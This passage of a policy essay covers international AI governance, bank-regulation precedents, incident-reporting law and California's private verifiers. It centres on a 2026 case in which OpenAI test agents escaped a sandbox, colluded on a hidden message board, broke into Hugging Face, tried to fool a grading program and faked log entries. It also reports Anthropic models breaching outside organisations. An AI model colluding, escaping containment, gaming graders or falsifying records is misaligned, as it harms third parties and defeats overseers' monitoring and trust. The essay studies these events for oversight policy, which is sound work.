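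The exercises did lead to agreement on method. In February 2026 members published a list of shared principles, such as stating a test's purpose in advance and reporting the test in enough detail for others to repeat it (UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*). In July they completed a first guide for outside evaluators, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It recommends using the same scoring rules for every model, and adapting the prompts to each model when measuring the most that model can do. This advice sensibly addresses the 2024 disagreement over reading comprehension.

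The guide covers only existing tests that a computer can mark. It leaves out red-teaming, agents, a model's tendency to misbehave, experiments on how much a model helps a person do something dangerous, and how to interpret the results. These subjects matter most for decisions about a frontier model. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that agents will get particular attention next.

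The guide could still gain some legal weight. The EU code of practice requires signatories' tests to be valid and reproducible, and a company could cite the guide as evidence that its tests meet this requirement. Singapore's proposed ISO standard for testing generative AI may also draw on the exercises, since Singapore helped lead all three.

Members of the network are not equally able to test AI models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) calls Kenya's part in the language exercise "extractive collaboration". Kenyans checked the Kiswahili answers and wrote that part of the analysis, but did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the test. The label is partly unfair to Singapore, because comparable results need a common set-up and somebody had to run it. But under this arrangement, Kenya could not use the exercise on its own to challenge a developer's claims.

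Institutes have also not settled how much to publish. Canada's has argued for as much openness as possible, except for details that could help an attacker or let developers train on the test questions. The race models give another reason for restraint, because rivals could use a published capability score for an unreleased AI model to learn how far behind they are. The joint tests avoided this problem by using public models. Jointly testing unreleased models would be more useful but would need strict confidentiality.

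### Two reports on the science

Governments have also commissioned a shared assessment of the evidence, the International AI Safety Report, which came out of the Bletchley summit. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, about a hundred experts write it, and some 30 countries nominate advisers. Full editions appeared in January 2025 and February 2026. The report may summarise what researchers know and where they disagree, but it does not recommend policies. The experts have no right to inspect a model or demand a company's data.

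The United Nations General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity. The United States voted against their appointment. The panel produces a yearly report for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments first held in Geneva in July 2026. The report must be relevant to policy without prescribing it, and the panel's remit excludes military AI.

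On 21 September the panel published findings on the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. According to *20多国发联合声明 吁对前沿AI设具约束力安全措施*, a report in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, the panel concluded that safeguards were not keeping pace with what AI could do, but did not predict a loss of control. It suggested several layers of protection, as in aviation and nuclear power, including limits on the tools agents can use and a way to shut them down. These suggestions are close to a recommendation but are not binding.

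Shared assessments can still affect a race. Two governments that disagree about the danger will not agree on a limit, and in Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms restrain themselves only if the risk of disaster is high enough. But neither report can show whether a particular developer is being careful.

### How bank regulators did it

The closest precedent for officials agreeing on common rules without a treaty is the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. Central banks of the leading industrial countries set it up in 1974, after the failure of the German bank Herstatt caused losses abroad. Its decisions have no legal force.

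Bank capital is the money that shareholders stand to lose before depositors and lenders do. It makes a bank safer, but it costs more than borrowed money. Suppose shareholders expect 15% a year and lenders 7%. A bank that funds a loan of 100 with 8 of capital and 92 of debt pays 7.64 a year. A rival with only 3 of capital pays 7.24 and can offer a cheaper loan. If a country raises its capital requirement alone, its banks lose business.

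After the Latin American debt crisis of 1982, Congress wanted banks to hold more capital, but American banks complained that their Japanese competitors held much less. In January 1987 the American and British authorities agreed on a common rule. Foreign banks needed access to New York and London, so other countries had reason to fear that the United States and Britain would impose the rule on their banks too. By July 1988 the whole Basel Committee had agreed on an accord.

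From the end of 1992, banks had to hold capital of at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk. A loan of 100 to a company required 8 of capital, a mortgage of the same size usually required 4, and a loan to the government of a rich country required nothing. The European Community put the rules into directives, American agencies issued regulations, and more than 100 countries eventually adopted some version of them.

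Patricia Jackson and colleagues found in *Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour* (1999), a study for the Basel Committee, that the average capital ratio at large banks in the leading industrial countries rose from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996. They could not be sure how much of this the 1988 Basel accord caused, because investors were also demanding safer banks. They also found that banks had learned to satisfy the accord's formula without becoming much safer, for instance by selling low-risk loans and keeping riskier ones that the formula put in the same category. It is also unclear whether the accord made competition between countries' banks more equal. John Wagster found in *Impact of the 1988 Basle Accord on International Banks* (1996) that shareholders in Japanese banks gained about 32% as the rules took shape.

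Since 2012 the committee's members have also reviewed one another's rules and published grades. In 2014 they graded the European Union "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest grade, but the EU faced no penalty beyond embarrassment.

The delays to the latest rules show how competition can return. The committee completed the rules in 2017 to apply from 2022, then allowed an extra year because of the pandemic. American regulators proposed their version in July 2023, but the banks campaigned against it, and it was still unfinished at the start of 2026. The EU applied most of the rules in January 2025 but twice postponed the part on trading risks, to January 2027, because it did not want its banks to face tougher rules than American banks. Britain moved its start date to January 2027 for similar reasons.

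Basel is therefore a more encouraging precedent for reaching an agreement than for keeping it. The AI network also starts from a weaker position. Bank supervisors could withdraw a licence, and the Basel Committee's members supervised nearly all the large international banks. Most AI institutes do not issue licences, and the network includes no Chinese body.

### Proposals for stronger institutions

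Lewis Ho and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, ask which jobs need an international body at all. They group them into four models:

| Body | Its job | Precedent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build expert agreement on risks and benefits | The UN climate panel | Little settled science, and political pressure |
| Advanced AI Governance Organisation | Set safety standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance | The UN's nuclear and aviation agencies | Keeping standards current, and persuading leading states to join |
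| Frontier AI Collaborative | Give poorer countries access to advanced AI | Partnerships that buy vaccines | Spreading dangerous capabilities along with useful ones |
| AI Safety Project | Concentrate researchers and computing power on safety | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Drawing researchers away from developers, and getting access to their models |

The two scientific reports already do much of the first job. The institutes' network does a small part of the second and a little of the fourth. Nobody yet monitors whether countries enforce safety standards, which is the job that would matter most in a race. The Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?* similarly complains that principles for AI governance in general are multiplying faster than the institutions to apply them. It recommends that the institutes become shared public infrastructure for testing and incident reporting.

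Robert Trager and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose that an international organisation do the monitoring. It would set minimum standards for oversight and certify countries that met them, leaving each government to regulate its own companies. Member countries would ban imports from uncertified countries of goods that contain or depend on AI, and could stop selling those countries the specialised chips that AI needs. Aviation works similarly. A UN agency audits how well each country oversees its airlines, and the United States can refuse new flights by airlines from countries whose oversight it finds inadequate.

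In the two-developer example, caution failed when developer B worked from a country with no fine. Certification gives B's government a reason to introduce one, because otherwise all its AI exporters lose customers. Trade then becomes a reason for strict rules, although it usually makes governments nervous about them.

The objections are serious. Customs officers cannot tell whether a company designed a chair with an uncertified model. A ban would have to survive a trade-law challenge, probably by invoking the national security exception. The scheme also excludes military AI, where governments may feel the most pressure to race. Above all, the United States and China would have to accept outside judgement of their oversight, or the other members would have to do without American and Chinese products.

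One idea discussed in 2026 is for middle powers, countries with large markets but few or no frontier developers, to jointly make access to their markets conditional on safety, for example on tests by a recognised institute. Suppose a developer earns 20% of its revenue in those countries and the extra caution would cost it 8%. It would do better to comply. If only a few small countries took part and accounted for 5% of its revenue, it would do better to leave. The threat therefore depends on the size of the group's combined market, and each member will be tempted to let the model in while the others hold out. Washington could also retaliate with tariffs. The European Union is in a sense already trying this alone, since the AI Act lets the Commission remove a model from a market of about 450 million people.

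### The September call and the Paris declaration

Some middle powers acted together in 2026, though without using trade. On 21 September, Finland's president and Norway's prime minister launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" at the United Nations. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) lists 22 endorsing leaders, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, and the president of the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counts 21 countries and the Commission.

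The leaders asked companies for mandatory testing before deployment and for independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and call governments together when AI passes agreed capability thresholds. The proposed institution resembles Ho and colleagues' governance organisation. The statement sets no thresholds, creates no agency and does not call for a slowdown, as The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* notes.

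The United States and China, where most frontier developers work, did not sign. Neither did France, Japan or Britain, which has the strongest AI safety institute.

The UN secretary-general welcomed the call, and several governments returned to the subject in Paris on 9 November with the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). Britain, France and Japan signed this time, along with Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. Nine companies also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Google, Meta and xAI did not sign, nor did any Chinese company.

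The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and name the institutes' network as one way to make results comparable. They also agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to build a public repository of tests. The developers commit to being able to shut down a model, including during training and internal use, which European law covers poorly. But they support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the declaration doesn't specify who decides when that is. It also contains no deadline or penalty. Governments gained the signatures of two leading American developers but gave up the most ambitious demand, the UN institution from the September call.

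### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, the two countries missing from both statements, have been talking to each other about AI. On 20 September the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents, and kept chip export restrictions out of the discussion (Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). At their summit in Washington a few days later, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up an alert system and a regular dialogue that would meet by November. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), and Beijing calls it the China-US AI Dialogue.

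A channel between the American and Chinese governments could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might take this for an attack by the American government. A quick, credible message could persuade them otherwise, but it will only be credible if both sides have agreed in advance what counts as an incident and who answers. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found on 17 November that public statements still did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

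Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). The next day, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. He had earlier expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, which is the kind of work the institutes do, but no such exchange has become public.

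Neither government has offered to slow down. Three days before the meeting, Washington tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent said the military understanding would not affect the competition and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely in the foreseeable future (The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). The narrower channel has better prospects, because a country can warn its rival about an accident without giving up any of its lead.

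## Reporting accidents, from aviation to the AI incidents of 2026

A government that warns a rival about an accident gives up little, but a company that does so may lose a great deal. Customers may leave, victims may sue and regulators may investigate. The lesson mostly helps its competitors, because the company already knows what went wrong.

Suppose five developers each have one accident a year. A developer that publishes an account of its accident loses 3 units, and each of the other four gains 1 because it can avoid the same mistake. If all five publish, each loses 3 and gains 4. But a developer that keeps quiet still gains the 4 without losing the 3, so all five keep quiet and nobody learns from the others' accidents. Developers have a similar incentive to cut corners on safety, though all of them are worse off when everyone does.

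A reporting scheme can reduce the harm a company suffers from reporting an accident, or it can penalise silence. If confidentiality and protection from punishment reduce that harm from 3 to 0.5, an average penalty for silence above 0.5 is enough to make reporting the better choice. Without those protections, the penalty would have to exceed 3. A penalty works only if somebody can discover the accidents that companies hide.

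### How aviation learned to collect mistakes

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington after a misunderstanding between its pilots and air traffic control, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the controllers in the same way and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew told their company, but NASA (2021) notes that there was no way to pass the information to other airlines. According to the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), United had reported the incident, and the industry's regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), said it did not know what to do with the information.

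In April 1976 the FAA and the space agency NASA started the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can use it to report anything they did or saw that they think made flying less safe. The FAA pays for the system, but NASA runs it. Few pilots would want to confess to the FAA, which can suspend their licences, but NASA has no power over them.

NASA's staff remove names, and usually airport codes, from the reports. According to General Aviation News (2019), they then destroy the paper and electronic originals, so no employer or court can demand them.

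The system also gives people who report some protection from punishment. A federal rule bars the FAA from using these reports in enforcement, except for information about accidents and crimes (NASA, 2016). If the FAA learns of the mistake in another way, it can still record a violation, but it will generally not impose a fine or suspension if the person filed a report within ten days, the mistake was unintentional, and they had no violation in the previous five years. Pilots therefore have a reason to report honest mistakes.

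The number of reports suggests that people trust this bargain. According to AOPA, the system received its millionth report in 2012 and 94,302 reports in 2017 alone, more than 1,800 a week. The total had passed 1.3 million by May 2017 (NASA, 2017).

NASA's analysts send alerts to people who can correct a fault, publish a newsletter and keep a public database that researchers can search. AOPA traces the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars airline crews from unnecessary conversation and tasks during critical phases of flight, to reports in the system, where people admit their own mistakes.

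It is harder to say how many crashes the system has prevented, because training, aircraft and air traffic control also improved over the same decades. Nor can the reports be used to measure how common a danger is. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, an online reference article, warns that people often treat the reports as valid statistics when they are not. If reports of pilots entering the wrong runway rise from 100 to 200 a year, the errors may have doubled, or pilots may have become twice as willing to report them.

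Some of this would transfer badly to AI. Aviation has hundreds of thousands of possible reporters, but there are only about a dozen frontier developers, so removing a company's name from a report of an unusual accident may do little to hide its identity. Aviation also protects individual people who report, not companies. If a developer could escape all penalties by reporting its own carelessness, it could continue risky practices as long as it filed the reports. A closer equivalent would be a confidential channel for the developers' engineers, who see the near misses first.

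Aviation also handles accidents separately from self-reported mistakes. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes whether or not the airline wants it to, and NASA's reporting system excludes them. An AI scheme would need both parts, because anonymous reports of near misses show where danger is building up, and an independent investigation shows what went wrong in a particular case.

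### What AI law makes companies report

Frontier developers now have reporting duties in the European Union and California, and New York's start on 1 January 2027.

| | EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| What counts | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental rights | Four kinds of "critical safety incident", three of which require actual harm | The same four kinds |
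| Deadline | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company knows or reasonably believes that an incident has occurred |
| Recipient | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| What becomes public | No routine publication of reports | A yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | A yearly anonymised summary from 2028 |
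| Largest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Both American laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the developer must then tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The EU separately requires providers of high-risk systems to report incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days.

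The American definition is narrow. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the statute, under which an incident is critical in four cases:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident.
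- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the most capable model in the world, the first category would not apply until somebody was hurt, and by then the government would probably already know. Arnold and Llerena argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that theft and loss of control should be reportable even when they cause no harm. They also point out that a company often cannot tell whether a model was deceptive, or has become more dangerous, until someone has investigated. Reports are supposed to start that investigation, so a law should not require companies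 to know the answer before they report.

The penalties are small. California's applies only to large developers, which earn more than $500 million a year, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. Even for the smallest of these, a $1 million penalty is less than one day's revenue. New York originally set its penalties at $10 million and $30 million but cut them to bring its law closer to California's, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains. It kept its much shorter reporting deadline. Uniform rules make compliance simpler for companies, but in this case the stricter state moved toward uniformity by lowering its penalties.

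California protects employees who report dangers, which makes it more likely that somebody will expose a hidden incident. New York's law has no such protection. Both states exempt the companies' reports from public-records requests. The California office can pass the reports to legislators, the governor and the federal government, but CalMatters (2025) reports that even they may receive versions without the trade secrets, which companies can remove.

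Nobody has published a count of the incidents that developers have reported under these laws. California's first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Mission Local reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. A count of zero would be hard to interpret, because so few events meet the definition of an incident.

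The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has worked on making incident reports comparable. Its *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025) proposes 29 criteria for describing an incident, such as the harm and the people affected. Shared criteria would help regulators in Sacramento and Brussels recognise that two companies had made the same mistake. The OECD also runs a monitor that collects incidents from news reports. It is useful for following publicly visible harms, but it misses any laboratory accident that journalists have not heard about.

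### Eight weeks of warnings at OpenAI

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 tested these arrangements. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with some of their safeguards switched off, when its agents escaped their closed test environment and attacked the other company. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August that shows who knew what, and when:

| Date | What happened | Who knew |
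|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents in training begin leaving messages for one another on an internal server | Nobody noticed, as far as the report shows |
| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission | An internal team sees one agent doing this and using the message board |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alarm during a hacking evaluation | On-call staff trace the cause and advise that the test need not stop |
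| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of the server | OpenAI's security responders, who take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the evaluations | |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects the attack but does not know who is behind it |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach | The public |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the breach to its own agents and tells Hugging Face | Both companies |
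| 21 July | OpenAI announces its part in the breach | The public |

OpenAI told Hugging Face what had happened on the same day it understood the incident, and told the public the next day. But the public announcement came a week after the attack had ended and eight weeks after one of OpenAI's teams had seen an agent reach the internet without permission.

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI found out about the attack. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Hugging Face, the victim, had therefore discovered the attack before OpenAI, which caused it, and OpenAI recognised its own agents only because the two companies shared what they knew.

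OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages at the start of July, and that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) more bluntly describes warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. The problem was less concealment than that different teams each had only part of the information, which a duty to report to the government cannot fix by itself.

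A well-designed reporting duty could have helped, though. If developers had 72 hours to report agents taking over part of their own network, a report on the 5 July discovery would have been due on 8 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began. Under California's 15-day deadline, it would have been due on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. An earlier report might not have warned Hugging Face, because officials would have had to read it and guess the next target. But having to explain the event to an outsider might have made OpenAI's managers look at it properly before they restarted the tests.

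OpenAI was quick to report the flaw its agents had found in the server software, telling the software's maker on 6 July. By long-standing custom, security researchers privately warn software companies so that they can fix flaws before attackers exploit them. AI developers had no comparable custom of telling each other when agents were cooperating in secret.

### Was any of it reportable?

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Nobody had died or been injured, which rules out three of the four categories.

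The fourth, deception, is less clear. The law excludes only evaluations designed to bring out the deceptive behaviour itself, and OpenAI's was designed to measure hacking skill, although KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the evaluation part of the definition was arguably met. They doubted that the breach showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and there was then no public information on whether the agents had tried to hide what they did.

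Two weeks after Snow's testimony, outside investigators published evidence that some of them had. The case for calling the incident reportable is therefore stronger than when the state rejected it, although the question of catastrophic risk remains. The law gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident after discovering it, but it doesn't specify what happens if a company learns only later that an incident was critical.

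The breach also fits the EU definition poorly, since it caused no deaths and no known damage to critical infrastructure. The code of practice sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. But most of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to sell, and the Commission could not fine anybody until 2 August. According to KQED, OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities.

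Neither of the American laws requires a developer to notify a company attacked by its agents. California's data breach law requires hacked companies to disclose breaches, but in a case like this one it would apply to Hugging Face, which knows less about the attacker than OpenAI does.

Other companies' cases also became public without any Californian duty to report them. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the earliest of the tests behind these breaches to April, at least three months before the disclosure. Meta also disclosed that its systems had gained access to an outside organisation without permission. In September, Reuters connected OpenAI to a May incident in which agents hijacked a German website, and the company had not disclosed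 it, according to Mission Local.

| Incident | When it happened | Who made it public | Reportable in California? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face on 16 July, and OpenAI on 21 July | No, according to the state |
| Anthropic's models at three organisations | During tests going back to April | Anthropic on 30 July | No, according to Mission Local |
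| The German website | May | Reuters in September | No, according to Mission Local |

Just after OpenAI's announcement, KQED warned that silence from other developers did not mean they had had no similar accidents. Within days, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar accidents. OpenAI's disclosure may have prompted them to search their own records, or made disclosure less embarrassing, since a company attracts less attention when it admits a breach after a rival has. Either would be good for shared learning, because it would mean that the first report makes the next more likely. But the timing alone cannot establish either explanation, and reporting is fragile if it depends on another company going first.

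### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI also let outsiders examine what had happened. Two staff members of METR, a testing nonprofit, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may misbehave, worked on OpenAI's premises for six days. They took no payment, although OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of one of its models to analyse the data. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out on the same day as OpenAI's own.

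They had access to about 1,300 records of individual agents at work, including the agents' written reasoning, and to 1.2 million entries from the message board. To test whether the agent records were complete, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their records accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board. This is a much stronger check than a company's assurance that it has handed everything over.

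About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 joined the attack. Around 95% of those involved ran on the model that OpenAI never intended to release. The agents' reasoning showed that they knew the attack was wrong and outside their task, but they joined because they thought it would help the group.

Early accounts said the agents were trying to steal the answers to a test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the program that marked the test worked, so that they could fool it. Many had tasks that nobody could complete as instructed, and the benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets are like this. A developer that knew only the early accounts might lock away its answers and think the problem solved. The later findings give it a reason to remove impossible tasks and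 check whether its agents can reach one another.

Around 7% of the records contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to do one thing while doing another. The fakes were small and easy to spot, and the agents' reasoning suggests they were meant to fool the marking program rather than people. But companies and investigators rely on these records to reconstruct accidents, so this may be the most important finding for other developers to know about.

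The three investigators acknowledged that they could not read so much text themselves and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also the model behind about 5% of the attackers. They made errors that the investigators sometimes missed for a while, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the agents had lied.

The terms of access further limited the investigation. OpenAI set the period covered as 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. The agreement also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, how it had investigated the breach, its planned repairs and how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text, and it removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. The investigators stated that, apart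 from cases they marked in the text, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the investigators had done a good job but had not covered OpenAI's organisational failures. That is a fair summary, because outsiders could check how the agents behaved, but the account of how managers responded comes only from OpenAI, which chose what to include. OpenAI also invited the investigators, picked the questions and kept the right to edit the report for confidentiality, as if an airline had set the terms for investigating its own crash.

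METR has proposed a fuller model, in which independent researchers would establish which models were involved and what safeguards were active, trace the causes in training, and judge whether the developer's repairs would work. The Decoder reports that METR expects such an investigation to take weeks or months, with a narrower initial investigation publishing basic facts sooner. OpenAI's invitation shows that the initial investigation is feasible at a busy company. The full one would require access to training data and methods, which developers guard most closely because rivals could use them. An investigator with legal powers and a duty of confidentiality could probably obtain more than one who depends on the company's goodwill, and could also investigate a company that refused to cooperate.

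### What the developers changed

OpenAI's report lists many changes, and those to its handling of warnings are the most relevant here. Software now monitors the reasoning and actions of models in training and testing for behaviour such as deception or attempts to get around safeguards. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. Staff receive the most serious alerts at any hour and are expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company is also writing down which behaviour requires escalation, who can stop a test and who tells affected outsiders.

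This reverses the decision of 27 June, when staff understood what had set off the alarm and let the test continue. OpenAI claims the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. It tested that claim on an accident it already understood, which is easier than recognising a new one.

There is much less evidence that other developers changed their practices because of OpenAI's accident. Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations after breaches of its own. The companies can also share information through the Frontier Model Forum, where outsiders cannot see it. A public report at least lets a regulator ask every other developer whether its agents could do the same thing.

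OpenAI has also asked California to strengthen SB 53, although it opposed the state's earlier and stricter bill, according to Mission Local. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that the company revealed the Hugging Face incident itself, because none of the summer's cases triggered the law. OpenAI has a commercial reason to want a wider duty to disclose. Its own disclosure brought bad publicity and an investigation by the state's attorney general, and a wider duty would expose its competitors to the same consequences. The proposal can still be a good one, because in the example of the five developers, each is willing to publish only if the other four must.

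## California's private verifiers

The outsiders who investigated OpenAI's agents worked on terms that the company set. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California laws that could make outside checks depend less on the company being examined. SB 813 creates a category of private verifiers, non-government bodies that a public authority approves to assess AI developers. AB 1405 requires anyone who sells certain AI audits to register with the state.

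### Regulation as a paid service

The fullest case for private verifiers comes from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, argue that governments lack the skill to write detailed technical rules for AI and cannot update them fast enough. Standards bodies have the skill, but voters cannot remove them, so they should not settle questions such as how much discrimination to tolerate. Hadfield and Clark divide the work as follows:

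1. The government sets the outcome it wants. This can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as realistic consent to facial recognition.
2. It licenses several private regulators, each of which has to show that its methods achieve the outcome.
3. The law requires companies to buy the services of a licensed regulator. A company can choose among them and switch.
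4. The private regulator sets requirements, monitors its clients and penalises violations. It may also build technology for the job, such as software that searches a car company's data for dangerous driving.
5. The government keeps measuring the results and can suspend or cancel a licence.

One of their examples is the risk that somebody uses a frontier model to make a biological weapon. The government would announce a date from which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company. A group of experts would judge applicants by a general principle, roughly that their work must give high confidence that attackers cannot get useful help from the model. The group would add more specific requirements as the science improved.

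Private verifiers could speed up oversight. A verifier that learns of a new way to trick models can add it to its tests within days, whereas a legislature would have to amend a law. Verifiers can also raise money from investors and pay engineers more than a government does. Officials would have fewer organisations to watch, perhaps five or ten verifiers instead of 1,000 companies.

The last advantage largely disappears for frontier AI. A state that licensed five verifiers to supervise a dozen developers would save little work, and it would still need experts who could judge the verifiers' methods. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would have to hire more technical staff and pay for serious oversight. They also doubt that a field with only two or three companies could support competing regulators.

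Measuring the outcome is harder still. Car accidents happen often enough for a government to compare one private regulator's clients with another's. If nobody has yet used a model to make a biological weapon, a careful verifier and a careless one have the same record, so the government has to judge their methods. China partly avoids this problem by setting limits on behaviour that testers can observe. A technical standard there requires generative AI services to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions they should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set they should answer. However, a model can pass such a test and still help a skilled attacker.

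The proposal could also ease competition between countries. Several governments could license the same verifier while keeping their own targets, so a developer could enter all their markets through one set of tests. Governments would have less reason to attract companies by relaxing their rules, because a common verifier would already have made compliance cheaper. Hadfield and Clark concede that companies might press a strict country to accept a verifier it distrusted.

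### How verifiers could start their own race

Hadfield and Clark want private regulators to compete on cost and efficiency, but not on how strictly they pursue the public goal, which the licence sets. The scheme works only if the government notices when a regulator becomes lenient.

Suppose twelve developers share four verifiers, and each developer pays 1 a year. A verifier with three clients earns 3. If it became more lenient than its rivals, two more developers might switch to it, and it would earn 5. If p is the probability that the government catches the lenient verifier and cancels its licence before it is paid, the verifier earns 5 × (1 − p) on average. This is less than 3 only if p is above 0.4.

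If a rival becomes lenient first, an honest verifier might have only one client left. By copying the rival it could get back to three clients and earn 3 × (1 − p), so honesty earns more only if p is above two thirds. This is the two-developer example with verifiers in place of developers. A government therefore has to act early, because leniency is harder to stop once one verifier has started.

Hadfield and Clark hope that verifiers will expose competitors who cheat, which would raise p. That may work against a single offender, but if every verifier has loosened its standards a little, none gains by starting an argument about them.

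### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on who should pay verifiers comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants with a high potential to pollute had to submit an environmental audit to the state's pollution regulator every year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test an alternative, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

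The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers selected about half of them at random for a reformed system and left the rest under the old rules. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could no longer choose a friendly one.
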